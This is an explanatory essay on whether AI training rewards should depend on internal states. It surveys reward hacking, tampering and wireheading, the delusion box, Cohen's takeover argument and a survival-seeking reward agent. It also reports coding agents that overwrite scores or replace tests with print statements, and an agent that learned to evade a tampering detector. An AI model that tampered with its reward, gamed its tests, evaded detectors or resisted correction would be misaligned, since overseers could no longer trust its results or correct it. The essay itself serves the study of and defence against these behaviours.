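# Should an AI's Training Reward Be Defined by Its Own Internal States?

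## What makes a reward internal or external

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a single number. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, control robots or write text. Nobody tells the system which action is right, so it tries different actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. The designer can convey goals to the system only through the reward, so it matters a great deal how the reward is defined.

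Designers usually use an externally specified reward, which they compute from something outside the system, such as a person's rating, a passed test or a won game. They can also use an internal-state reward, which they compute from the system's own variables, such as its battery level or prediction error. Two concerns matter when choosing between them: how easily the system can corrupt the reward signal, and how well designers can predict what the trained system will do in new situations.

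### The reinforcement learning loop

In a delivery robot, the agent is the learning program that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything that program deals with. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image and a battery reading, and chooses an action, such as turning left, setting down a parcel or heading for the charger. One step later it receives a reward and a new observation, and the cycle repeats. An observation usually reveals only part of the environment's true state. For example, a camera image of the front of a house doesn't show the dog behind it.

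The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and learning consists of changing the policy. The aim is a high total of reward over time rather than a high next reward. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on stand for the coming rewards, the agent tries to maximize the expected return,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a common setting in experiments, a reward that comes a hundred steps later counts for about 37 percent as much.

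Many agents also learn to estimate the value of a state, which is the return they can expect from then on. Leaving the depot with a full load brings the robot no reward, but it has a high value because deliveries follow. This estimate is inside the agent, while the reward comes from a separate component, which researchers call the critic. The difference matters for safety because later rewards will correct a wrong estimate of value, but nothing in the loop corrects a wrong reward.

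### Inside the body, outside the agent

Whether a reward is internal or external depends on where the agent ends. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. By that rule, a robot's motors and sensors are outside the agent, as are an animal's muscles. The computation of the reward is always outside too, wherever it physically runs, because it defines the task.

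One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step, its agent decides whether to search, wait or go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and each time the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. The battery is in the robot's body but is part of the agent's environment. The reward depends on both the cans collected and the battery's charge.

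So in the textbook's sense every reward is external. Researchers who started from animals used the same theory and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) divided the environment into an external part and an internal part, which consists of systems inside the organism but outside the learning agent. They put the critic in the internal part. Even a pat on the head is only a stimulus until the animal's internal environment turns it into a reward signal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) adopted this division in a later paper with the same main title and pointed out that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, so rewards can't be classified by where they originate.

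Sorting rewards by the information that goes into them also fails, because that information can come from both inside and outside the agent. As Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, the reward from food depends on both the food and how full the animal is, and a curiosity reward depends on both outside events and the agent's ability to predict them.

Psychologists call motivation "intrinsic" when people do something for its own sake and "extrinsic" when they do it for some outcome. These terms do not match "internal" and "external". *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, calls motivation extrinsic when "an expert or need" supervises the learning, which would seem to include a reward for keeping a battery charged. But another survey, *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, includes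 robots that maintain their internal needs in its discussion of intrinsic motivation.

Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates internal from external rewards. They think the difference is a matter of how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success, as eating does more directly than play. They support this with experiments in which a search procedure, rather than a designer, chose the reward function. In one experiment, an agent looked for food in a small grid world. The food's location changed, and the agent could not sense where it was. The agent's fitness score rose when it ate. The search tried different combinations of two rewards, one for having eaten and one for doing something the agent had not done recently in the same state.

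Across 200 sampled environments, agents rewarded only for eating reached an average fitness of about 1. They got stuck because their faulty model of the world kept predicting food where they had found it before. Agents that moved at random reached about 61. The best mixture of food and novelty rewards reached 409, with far more weight on novelty than on food. The same search, optimizing the same fitness score, thus produced both an internal, curiosity-like reward and an ordinary food reward. This is decent support for a continuum between internal and external rewards, at least in worlds this small. It has no bearing on corruption, since the agents could not interfere with their own critic.

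### Three questions in place of one

"Internal" runs together several facts about a reward that can come apart. It helps to ask about them separately:

1. What does the reward measure?
2. Where does the computation run?
3. Which parts of that computation can the agent influence?

Writers on AI safety mostly use "agent" to mean the whole trained system, including its body and memory, and the questions are easiest to apply with that definition. The answer to the measurement question determines whether a reward counts as an internal-state reward, while the danger of corruption depends mainly on the answer to the influence question.

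Suppose the delivery company gives its robot one point for every parcel that the robot's camera counts on a doorstep. The reward measures something outside the robot, but the camera and the program that counts the parcels are on board. The robot can change the count by delivering parcels, as the company intends, but also by choosing where to point the camera.

Now suppose the company gives the robot one point for every minute the battery stays between 20 and 80 percent full. This reward depends on a state of the robot's own body. The robot may compute the reward on board, or the gauge may send its readings by radio to a server in the company's office that computes it. In the second case, an external computation uses an internal variable. The robot can influence the charge by driving to the charger. Whether it can also tamper with the gauge or the program that checks the range depends on how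 the engineers built the system.

On these assumptions, the battery reward may well be harder to corrupt than the parcel reward. A robot with wheels and a tray cannot do much to a gauge inside a sealed case, but it has to be able to turn the camera that counts the parcels. This ranking depends on the engineering, and it would reverse if a customer's doorbell camera counted the parcels and the battery level were a number in a file that the robot's software could overwrite.

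Internal variables themselves are a mixed lot. The main candidates for a reward are these:

- Bodily needs, such as charge, fuel or temperature, where the reward depends on how close the variable is to its target.
- Prediction error, the gap between what the agent's model of the world forecast and what then happened. Some designs pay for finding such gaps and others for closing them.
- Appraisals resembling emotion, which are running assessments of how new, how controllable or how helpful to the agent's goals a situation is.
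- Confidence, meaning how certain a language model (a program that generates text) is of its output, or how well its repeated answers agree.
- Self-assigned grades, as in the experiments of Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, where a model gave its own answer a score between 0 and 1 and, in one condition, received that score as its reward.
- Beliefs and activations: the agent's estimate of the state of the world, or the numbers inside its neural network, from which a small classifier can read a property such as likely falsehood.

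These signals differ in how easily the agent can change them. A robot can raise its charge without tampering only by finding electricity. A language model that grades itself can raise its grade just by writing a higher number, which breaks the textbook's condition that the agent must not be able to change the reward at will. Confidence and activations are harder to classify because training on the reward also changes the network that produces them.

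### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

Reward hacking is the broad term for getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Reward tampering is narrower. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use it for cases in which the agent improperly influences the process that produces the reward, which excludes merely gaming a badly written rule. One form is reward-function tampering, in which the agent changes the rule or program that turns information into reward. The other is input tampering, in which the agent falsifies the information that the program receives.

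Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, distinguishes reward hacking from tampering in a simulated world where picking up a key relieves one of the agent's artificial needs. An agent that keeps dropping the key and picking it up again is hacking the reward, but the reward process still works as designed. An agent that presses a button to reset its needs to zero is tampering. Metoyer classes this as input tampering because the button changes the level of need that the reward function takes as input, not the function itself.

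Both of the delivery robot's rewards are open to every one of these failures, given enough access:

| | Parcel reward | Battery reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking without tampering | The robot lifts a delivered parcel and sets it down again, so that it counts twice | The robot stays beside the charger all day and delivers nothing |
| Input tampering | It points the camera at a poster of parcels | It feeds the gauge a steady voltage from another source |
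| Reward-function tampering | It edits the counting program so that each parcel counts as ten | It widens the permitted range to 0–100 percent |
| Setting the signal directly | It writes a high number where the learning program looks up its reward | It does the same |

By the bottom row it no longer makes any difference what the reward was supposed to measure.

These categories are harder to separate in practice. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. They classify this as reward hacking rather than wireheading. It looks more like input tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definitions, because the gripper made the camera image misleading but did not change the rule for judging it.

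"Wireheading" has the least settled meaning of the three words. It goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains through an electrode. The rats soon became addicted to pressing it, and according to Everitt and colleagues, they even forgot to eat and sleep. Writers on AI use the word in several ways. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a set of software demonstrations, applies it to an agent that takes control of its reward signal or its sensors. Its example is a tile in a grid world that lets the agent replace every later reward with a number of about 10¹⁶. Africa and Ting also apply the word to any manipulation of the measurement process.

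In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) use "direct wireheading" for an agent that satisfies its goal by deluding itself, and distinguish this from an agent that skews the evidence about what its goal should be. A forum explainer, *what is wireheading*, also uses "wireheading" for an AI that drugs people into feeling good when its task was to make them happy.

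*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short online post, gives the narrowest definition of wireheading, which covers only direct interference with the signal that enters the learning algorithm (the bottom row of the table). This definition is more useful than the wider ones because "reward tampering" already covers those.

### What it means to generalize predictably

Even an uncorrupted reward can produce a policy that surprises its designer. Trained behaviour generalizes predictably if someone who knows the reward and the training situations can say in advance what the policy will do in new situations. A policy can be predictable in this sense and still not be much use, like a robot that halts in every street it does not recognize.

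The worrying case is goal misgeneralization, in which the system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. If every house in the training town had a lamp over the door, the robot may have learned to put parcels under lamps, which earned full reward there. In a town with street lamps, it could then navigate well but leave the parcels on the pavement, without having tampered with anything. As *Clarifying wireheading terminology* notes, a trained policy's goal is not necessarily the reward function.

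The battery reward has the same weakness. If every charger in training stood under a blue sign, the robot may have learned to look for blue signs. Still, a reward based on an internal variable may work better in new places. Singh and colleagues observe that an organism's internal environment stays relatively unchanged across individuals and generations while the world around them varies, which can favour rewards tied to internal features. A battery at 50 percent means the same thing in every town, whereas parcels and doorsteps differ, and a counting program may misjudge them. But only the measurement stays constant, and the robot still has to find the chargers in each new town, just as it has to find the doors.

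## How an agent can tamper with its reward

An agent has a reason to tamper with its reward if tampering would get it more reward than doing the task. Whether it can tamper depends on which parts of the reward process its actions can affect. A causal diagram makes those parts easier to find.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it is trying to maximize, and circles for everything else. Dotted arrows run into the squares and mark what the agent knows when it decides. If a delivery robot gets a point for each parcel that its own program counts, two of the paths in its diagram might be:

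action → parcels on the doorstep → reward

action → counting program → reward

The company wants the robot to earn its points along the upper path. The lower path exists only if the robot can alter the program.

Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. So changing something can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. If the engineers remove the arrow from the robot's actions to the counting program, the robot no longer has an incentive to edit the program, however capable it becomes.

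A diagram can rule out a tampering incentive but cannot prove that there is one, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. For example, a robot whose program already gave it the maximum reward in every situation would gain nothing by editing that program.

Some variables affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions. The robot's street map is one example, because it affects the robot's points only through the routes the robot chooses. The agent's only reason to influence such a variable is to make it more informative, so the robot has no reason to make the map look more favourable than the streets really are. Several of the defences below try to put the reward function in the same position as the map.

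### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through both kinds of tampering in a small gridworld, where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. To make reward-function tampering possible, they put the settings of the reward function on the floor of the grid. At each step the agent receives

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

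where a and b are each either +1 or −1. Each setting has its own tile, and flips when the agent stands on it. The designers intend a = +1 and b = −1, but the game starts with the two the wrong way round, so that it rewards rocks. Another tile represents the user, who corrects both settings when the agent passes.

An ordinary reward-maximizing agent does best by setting both a and b to +1 and then pushing in both rocks and diamonds. A rock and a diamond together then earn 2 points per step, whereas under the intended settings they would cancel out to 0. Walking around the user to avoid being corrected also counts as tampering, even though the agent touches nothing.

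In input tampering, the reward function stays fixed but relies on the agent's own view, which covers only four tiles. Standing on a special tile adds a fake diamond to this view, and the fake moves with the agent like a picture taped over part of a camera lens. A fifth fake would clear them all from the view, so the agent gets the most reward by collecting four and walking to the goal area, where the reward function counts them as real.

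Covering the lens also blocks the agent's own view, because it uses the same camera to find its way. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for this reason, sharing a sensor partly restrains tampering. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

One remedy for reward-function tampering goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who met the problem while designing programs that could rewrite all of their own code, including the reward function. His solution was to let the agent judge every future it considers by the reward function it has now. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the coming states of the world, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the reward functions in force when they arrive, an ordinary agent plans to maximize

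R(S₁; θ₁) + R(S₂; θ₂) + R(S₃; θ₃) + …

and Schmidhuber's agent plans to maximize

R(S₁; θ_now) + R(S₂; θ_now) + R(S₃; θ_now) + …

Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization. The agent no longer gains by flipping the settings on the floor, because it uses the current settings to score the resulting heap of rocks and diamonds. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates a 2016 result by Everitt and others, which reached the same conclusion for agents that can modify themselves. Self-modification is harmless if the agent evaluates futures with its current utility function, and dangerous if the agent is "hedonistic", meaning that it cares about the score it will be getting by then.

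The reward function may still change. If the user corrects it, an agent that has spent ten steps pushing rocks into the goal area will spend the next ten pushing them out again. There are two ways to build an agent whose reward function may change, and they lead to very different behaviour.

The protective variant foresees that a change to its reward function would make its later self pursue a different goal, which is bad by its present standards, so it tries to keep the reward function as it is. In the gridworld, it gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the settings, which locks in the designers' mistake without any tampering with the settings.

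The indifferent variant plans as if its current reward function would guide all of its future actions, even though this is false. Changes to the function therefore don't affect its plans, so it neither seeks nor avoids them. It passes the user on its way, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

These results rest on three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other agents could read it, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.
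- The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise an agent might change it just to see how the user reacts and learn something from that.
- The reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force at the time.

The protective variant needs all three assumptions, but the indifferent variant does not need the one about information if it plans as though it will never see its later reward functions.

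Indifference looks like the better choice for a designer who expects to have made mistakes. But an agent that gives no weight to changes in its reward function has no reason to prevent harmful ones, which *The Veto Variable* lists as a separate risk. Everitt and colleagues suspect that designers may sometimes get a protective or an indifferent agent without choosing it. Some versions of SARSA, a learning algorithm that values actions by what the agent will really do next, may be protective, while Q-learning, which values them by the best thing the agent could do next, may be indifferent.

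Neither variant prevents input tampering. An agent can leave its reward function untouched, judge everything by it, and still feed it false information.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines a pure case of input tampering. It describes a hypothetical device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to turn what comes in from the world into any observation the agent likes.

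The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical ideal that considers every computable world consistent with its observations so far and picks the action with the best expected result. No real computer could run one. They differ only in what they are trying to maximize and how they weigh the future:

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | The reward signal, between 0 and 1, that arrives with each observation | Sets the signal to 1 permanently |
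| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal, recognized from its observations, as soon as possible | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction seeker | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | What it learns about the world | Avoids relying on it |

When does the reward seeker begin to cheat? Let p be the probability it assigns to the box being real, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if the box is real. Using the box brings in at least p × 1, even if the agent gets nothing at all should the box turn out not to exist. Honest work brings in at most

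p × r + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p(1 − r)

even if it earns a perfect reward in every world without a box. Cheating is certain to be the better bet once p > 1 − p(1 − r), which rearranges to

p > 1/(2 − r).

With an honest reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, so the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. With an honest reward of 0.9, it must be about 91 percent sure. Both estimates are biased against using the box, so the agent may well switch earlier. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but probably not for long if the agent can quickly test whether the box works.

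The goal seeker can tamper on much weaker evidence, because each extra step halves the value it places on success. If it could fake success in 3 steps and honest success would take 10, it would need only a probability above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128, that the faked success would count.

The knowledge seeker resists using the box because a program it wrote itself can't teach it anything about the world behind the box. The prediction seeker is rewarded for predicting its observations, so it uses the box to block out the real world and make them predictable. Both rewards are internal, but only the prediction seeker's can be corrupted this way, so knowing that a reward is internal isn't enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. The result for the knowledge seeker is also a little weaker than it may seem. Ring and Orseau offer arguments more than full proofs, and this one applies to an ideal agent that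 already knows how its world works and shows only that it won't use the box consistently.

### When a deluded agent wants to survive

Ring and Orseau next put the agent's own program inside the world, where other things could read and overwrite it. A reward seeker with the box switched on might otherwise seem harmless, but now it could lose its program.

They compared the reward seeker with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. A reward seeker that makes the best use of the box receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step until something replaces its program. The two agents therefore score the same in every situation, and the same policy is best for both. The reward seeker ends up behaving as if survival were its only goal, although its designers never specified that goal.

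The argument covers only a special case. The agent's program can take just two forms, the original and a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the reward to 0. The box must also let the agent fake its reward while still receiving accurate information about the world, so that it can see threats coming. The equivalence holds for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to approach this behaviour over time, which is plausible, but they do not prove it.

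The condition on information matters most in practice. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations to satisfy themselves, so they can't use the box and observe their surroundings at the same time. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. An agent doesn't face this choice if its reward arrives on a separate channel from its other information, as it does in most reinforcement learning systems.

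### Can an agent tell the reward from what it stands for?

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had discovered its box. An agent in the real world would first have to work out where its reward comes from. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this process leads towards tampering. If people send a large reward to signal that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

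Their example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1 (Cohen and Hutter retell it in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*). A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which of the two determines its reward, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with another number in front of the lens. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the theory that reward comes from the box but is consistent with the theory that it comes from the camera.

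The experiment can have only one result, because the reward always travels through the camera. The agent can break the link between the box and the reward, but it can't get a reward that bypasses the camera. After that, the agent's best plan is to make sure the camera sees a 1 for as long as possible. Some risk to the camera always remains, from asteroids or from people, and using more energy can always reduce it a little further. Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would compete with humanity for every usable joule on Earth.

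In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment, including about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding things out.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the intended explanation of its reward.
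4. Experiments to test the rival explanations are cheap.
5. The actions open to it are rich enough that some way of taking over the world probably exists, and it is likely to find one.
6. It would beat less capable opponents, such as humans, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The argument depends heavily on the third assumption, which Cohen agrees can fail. A chess program can explain its reward simply, as the result of winning. The alternative explanation involves a planet, a computer and a scoring device that somebody could interfere with, and is so much more complicated that the program would never use a move to test it. For an agent that already has to understand computers and cameras for its work, the alternative adds almost no complexity.

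The interviewers suggest putting paper in front of the camera during training and pressing a button to tell the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replies that the camera theory can be revised to "what the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button". Each such revision makes the theory slightly more complicated, and he would like to see research on whether enough of them could make the agent stop considering it. The interviewers also suggest that an agent could just overwrite its own memory and leave the world alone. Cohen answers that people would notice and switch it off, so this would bring reward in the long run only if the agent also stopped them. He is no more hopeful about using other AI systems to guard the agent, because a very capable agent could offer to secure maximal reward for the guards too.

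He concedes that the argument does not apply to short-sighted agents. If an agent cares only about its next five rewards, an experiment uses up too much of the time that matters to it, and the fourth assumption fails. He has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption.

Alex Turner's more basic objection, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that training by reward does not in general produce a system that pursues reward. His essay is about methods that adjust a policy directly without building a model of the world. Cohen replies that an agent placed in one unfamiliar video game after another can succeed only by treating some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and that the agent can interfere with that observation.

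The paper experiment is hard to fault for an agent that infers its goal from a signal. It is far less certain that this would lead to catastrophe, since that requires all six assumptions to hold at once, and designers have some control over at least three of them. Still, the argument also applies to signals inside the agent, because a battery gauge reads the battery's charge just as the camera reads the box.

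### Tampering outside theory

Recent evidence of tampering with externally specified rewards comes largely from AI systems that write code. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, examined public records of five systems that try to improve themselves. In these systems, a language model works inside a harness, the surrounding program that supplies it with tools and memory. The system edits its harness, tests the new version on a set of tasks and keeps versions that do well. Its edits can therefore change the code that runs the tests and records the results. The paper opens with an example of a long, mostly harmless edit in which two lines save an accuracy of 1.0 in place of the measured value.

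An AI auditor found at least one case of tampering in 85 percent of iterations of the ADAS system, 74 percent for HyperAgents, 63 percent for DGM, 30 percent for ScientistOne and 18 percent for AFlow. Tampered code often persisted through the versions that led to the best agent.

These rates cover more than reward tampering in the strict sense, because Wang and colleagues also count edits that use data without permission, credit a result to the wrong source or leave out a required part, whether or not the edit raised the score. The auditor also makes mistakes. On edits the researchers had planted, it told tampering from harmless changes about 90 percent of the time. When it had to find the tampering unaided, it caught 75 percent and raised a false alarm on 6 percent of the harmless edits. A single long change gives it many chances to raise a false alarm, so the highest figures may be somewhat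 inflated. Still, the spread from 18 to 85 percent is hard to explain by auditor error alone, which suggests that the design of the system matters a great deal.

Language models can also learn to tamper during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers gave a model permission to change the tests that graded its code. It learned to replace the checks with print statements, so any program got full marks. The researchers say this set-up isn't typical of real training, and that they chose it because it makes the behaviour easy to study.

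Older experiments are weaker evidence. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so in less than 1 percent of trials, but further training against the behaviour did not eliminate it. The main reservation in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, is that a curriculum this artificial may never arise naturally. The reviewers consider the experiment, together with a 2025 study of reasoning models that gamed their instructions, a consistent but weak signal.

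### Keeping the agent away from its reward

The simplest defence is to stop the agent from influencing the process that computes its reward. A company can run its tests on a separate machine and deny the agent permission to edit them, which *From Rebound to Remedy* says is generally easier than its own, more elaborate remedy. This is an obvious first step for coding systems. However, Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most barriers. Isolation is also limited when the grader is a person, because raters have to look at the work and it can influence them.

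Everitt and colleagues prefer to remove the agent's motive for tampering. One of their proposals treats the reward function as an unknown fact about what the user wants, which the agent can learn about but not alter. The reward function then plays the same role as the robot's street map. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, such an agent goes straight to the user, because it expects to learn something there. However, the agent may ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative, or may press the user for information by unpleasant means. To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's whole history of observations, or on its beliefs about the world instead of raw observations.

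Another approach is to change how the agent learns from feedback it can tamper with. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020), a supervisor scores actions by how good they are overall, including their later consequences. The agent then needs to maximize only the next score and has no reason to prepare future opportunities for tampering. At each step, the agent also draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

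Suppose a supervisor gives a score of 1 for picking an apple and 0 for pressing a button, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next score. An ordinary learner receives 10 after pressing the button and 1 after picking an apple, so it learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, the agent asks for a score on an action that may differ from the one it just took. If it just pressed the button, it receives 11 when it asks about the apple and 10 when it asks about the button. If it didn't press the button, it receives 1 and 0. The apple scores 1 more in both cases, so the agent learns to pick it.

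The general proof has the same structure. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ the supervisor's honest score for it, c the corruption, and ∇log π(k) the direction in which the policy must change to make k more likely. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

The corruption is a separate factor because it depends on the action the agent took, which is independent of k. The last factor is always zero, since making some actions more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. Multiplying by zero removes the corruption and leaves only the uncorrupted score.

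All of this assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every answer. If the agent can replace all its feedback with a constant, the feedback carries no information and no method will work. If the agent can win over the supervisor so that some answers improve more than others, the corruption no longer cancels out. This seems the more likely danger with human supervisors.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks transmits the feedback as a number, and the agent can change that number by pushing the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampered if the number received was ever more than 10 away from the true one.

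| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
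| Learning from the true reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent with nothing to gain from the blocks still disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes, so the better version of decoupled approval could hardly have done better. Most of the improvement came from using approval and making agents short-sighted, before decoupling was added. Agents trained on plain approval tampered with the blocks when they came across them but did not seek them out.

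The detector caught all the tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But an agent trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each one a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

The experiment assumed away the hard problem of obtaining a supervisor that can identify good actions. Its supervisor was a neural network that could already identify them because it had been trained on the true reward. Each result also averages only two training runs.

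### The same diagram for an internal variable

Suppose now that the delivery company rewards its robot for keeping its motor near 40 °C. That temperature is the set point, the target value of an internal variable. The path from action to reward looks like this, with the set point feeding into the comparison from the side:

action → motor temperature → thermometer → comparison with the set point → reward

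For a program that writes code and gets its reward from a set of tests, the corresponding path is:

action → code → test run → comparison with the expected results → reward

Each link in one chain has a counterpart in the other, and each offers an opening:

| Where the agent intervenes | External reward: tests of its code | Internal reward: motor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| The thing measured | Writes code that works only for the cases in the tests | Parks in the shade and delivers nothing |
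| The measurement | Falsifies the output of the test run | Holds something cool against the thermometer |
| The standard | Changes the expected results to match its own | Moves the set point to whatever the temperature is now |
| The scoring rule | Counts failures as passes | Counts any temperature as perfect |
| The reward signal | Overwrites the recorded score | Overwrites the recorded reward |

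The top row is reward hacking without tampering, and isolation does not help against it. Moving the set point is a particular concern because it makes reward easy to get at any later temperature and may require changing only one stored number. This is reward-function tampering, so current-reward-function optimization applies. A robot that judges the future by today's set point gains nothing from moving it, and the indifferent variant of this method would also let engineers adjust the set point without resistance.

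The thermometer is harder to protect by changing the robot's motives, but the robot may have its own reason to leave it alone. If the robot uses the same thermometer to decide when to slow down, tampering with it to gain reward also means driving with a false reading, and the motor may burn out. A program that writes code isn't damaged in this way when the code fails in use. The robot's reason is weaker if it can estimate the temperature by other means, such as from how much current the motor draws. It could then fake the thermometer reading and use its own estimate to decide when to slow down, which would put it in the same position as Ring and Orseau's reward seeker.

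Decoupled approval is harder to apply when the reward comes from a thermometer. It needs an evaluator that can score an action the agent has not taken, as a supervisor can. A thermometer measures only the temperature that resulted from what the robot did. To score an action the robot did not take, the engineers would have to add a model that predicts what the temperature would have been, and then keep the robot from tampering with that model.

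## How rewards for meeting bodily needs work

A delivery robot rewarded for keeping its motor near 40 °C needs a rule for converting the motor's temperature into a reward. Engineers could write that rule in many ways, but the best-known version comes from research on why animals eat, drink and keep warm.

### From drive to reward

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an unmet need creates a drive, and that whatever reduces the drive acts as a reward. His theory dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it could not easily explain some facts. Animals often eat before they run short of anything, and people work for money, which does not itself meet a bodily need. Food that an experimenter puts into a vein does not act as a reward, although it meets the need just as well.

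Another group of models treated eating and drinking as corrections that begin when an internal variable leaves its set point, much as a thermostat turns on the heating. Keeping internal variables such as temperature or blood sugar within narrow limits is called homeostasis. These models did not explain how a hungry animal learns which actions lead to food. Reinforcement learning explains this but takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2011), in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, combined the two by using Hull's fall in drive as the reward for a learning algorithm. Robot designers had already tried this, as they acknowledge. They added a general formula for drive and a proof that an agent maximizing this reward also keeps its body stable. Their 2014 paper, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*,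 applied the theory to a range of animal experiments.

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the levels of the internal variables, and h₁*, h₂* and so on their set points. The drive is

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where n and m are constants. The reward for moving from one moment to the next is the fall in drive,

r = D(t) − D(t+1)

which is negative when the drive rises.

Take an animal with a single need, energy, and a set point of 100. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. Three equal portions of food, each worth 20 units, then earn very different rewards:

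| Change in energy level | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | 1,600 | 400 | +1,200 |
| 80 to 100 | 400 | 0 | +400 |
| 100 to 120 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The model predicts that food is most rewarding to a hungry animal, less rewarding to one that is nearly full, and has negative reward for one that has had enough. Rats fit the first part of this prediction. When each food reward requires more work than the last, hungrier rats work longer before giving up. This part of the prediction depends on n being larger than m. If n and m were equal, the drive would equal the distance from the set point, and the first two portions would each give a reward of 20.

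The same curve also makes the agent cautious. At a level of 60, a guaranteed 20 units gives a reward of 1,200, while a coin toss between 40 units and nothing gives an average reward of 800.

A deficit in one need also reduces the reward for meeting another. If the animal is also 60 units short of water, eating enough to go from 60 to 80 reduces the combined drive by only about 317. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with findings that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

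### Why starving in order to eat does not pay

If relieving hunger earns reward, an agent might try to make itself hungry on purpose. To see why it gains nothing by this, write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drives that follow. With discount factor γ, the total reward is

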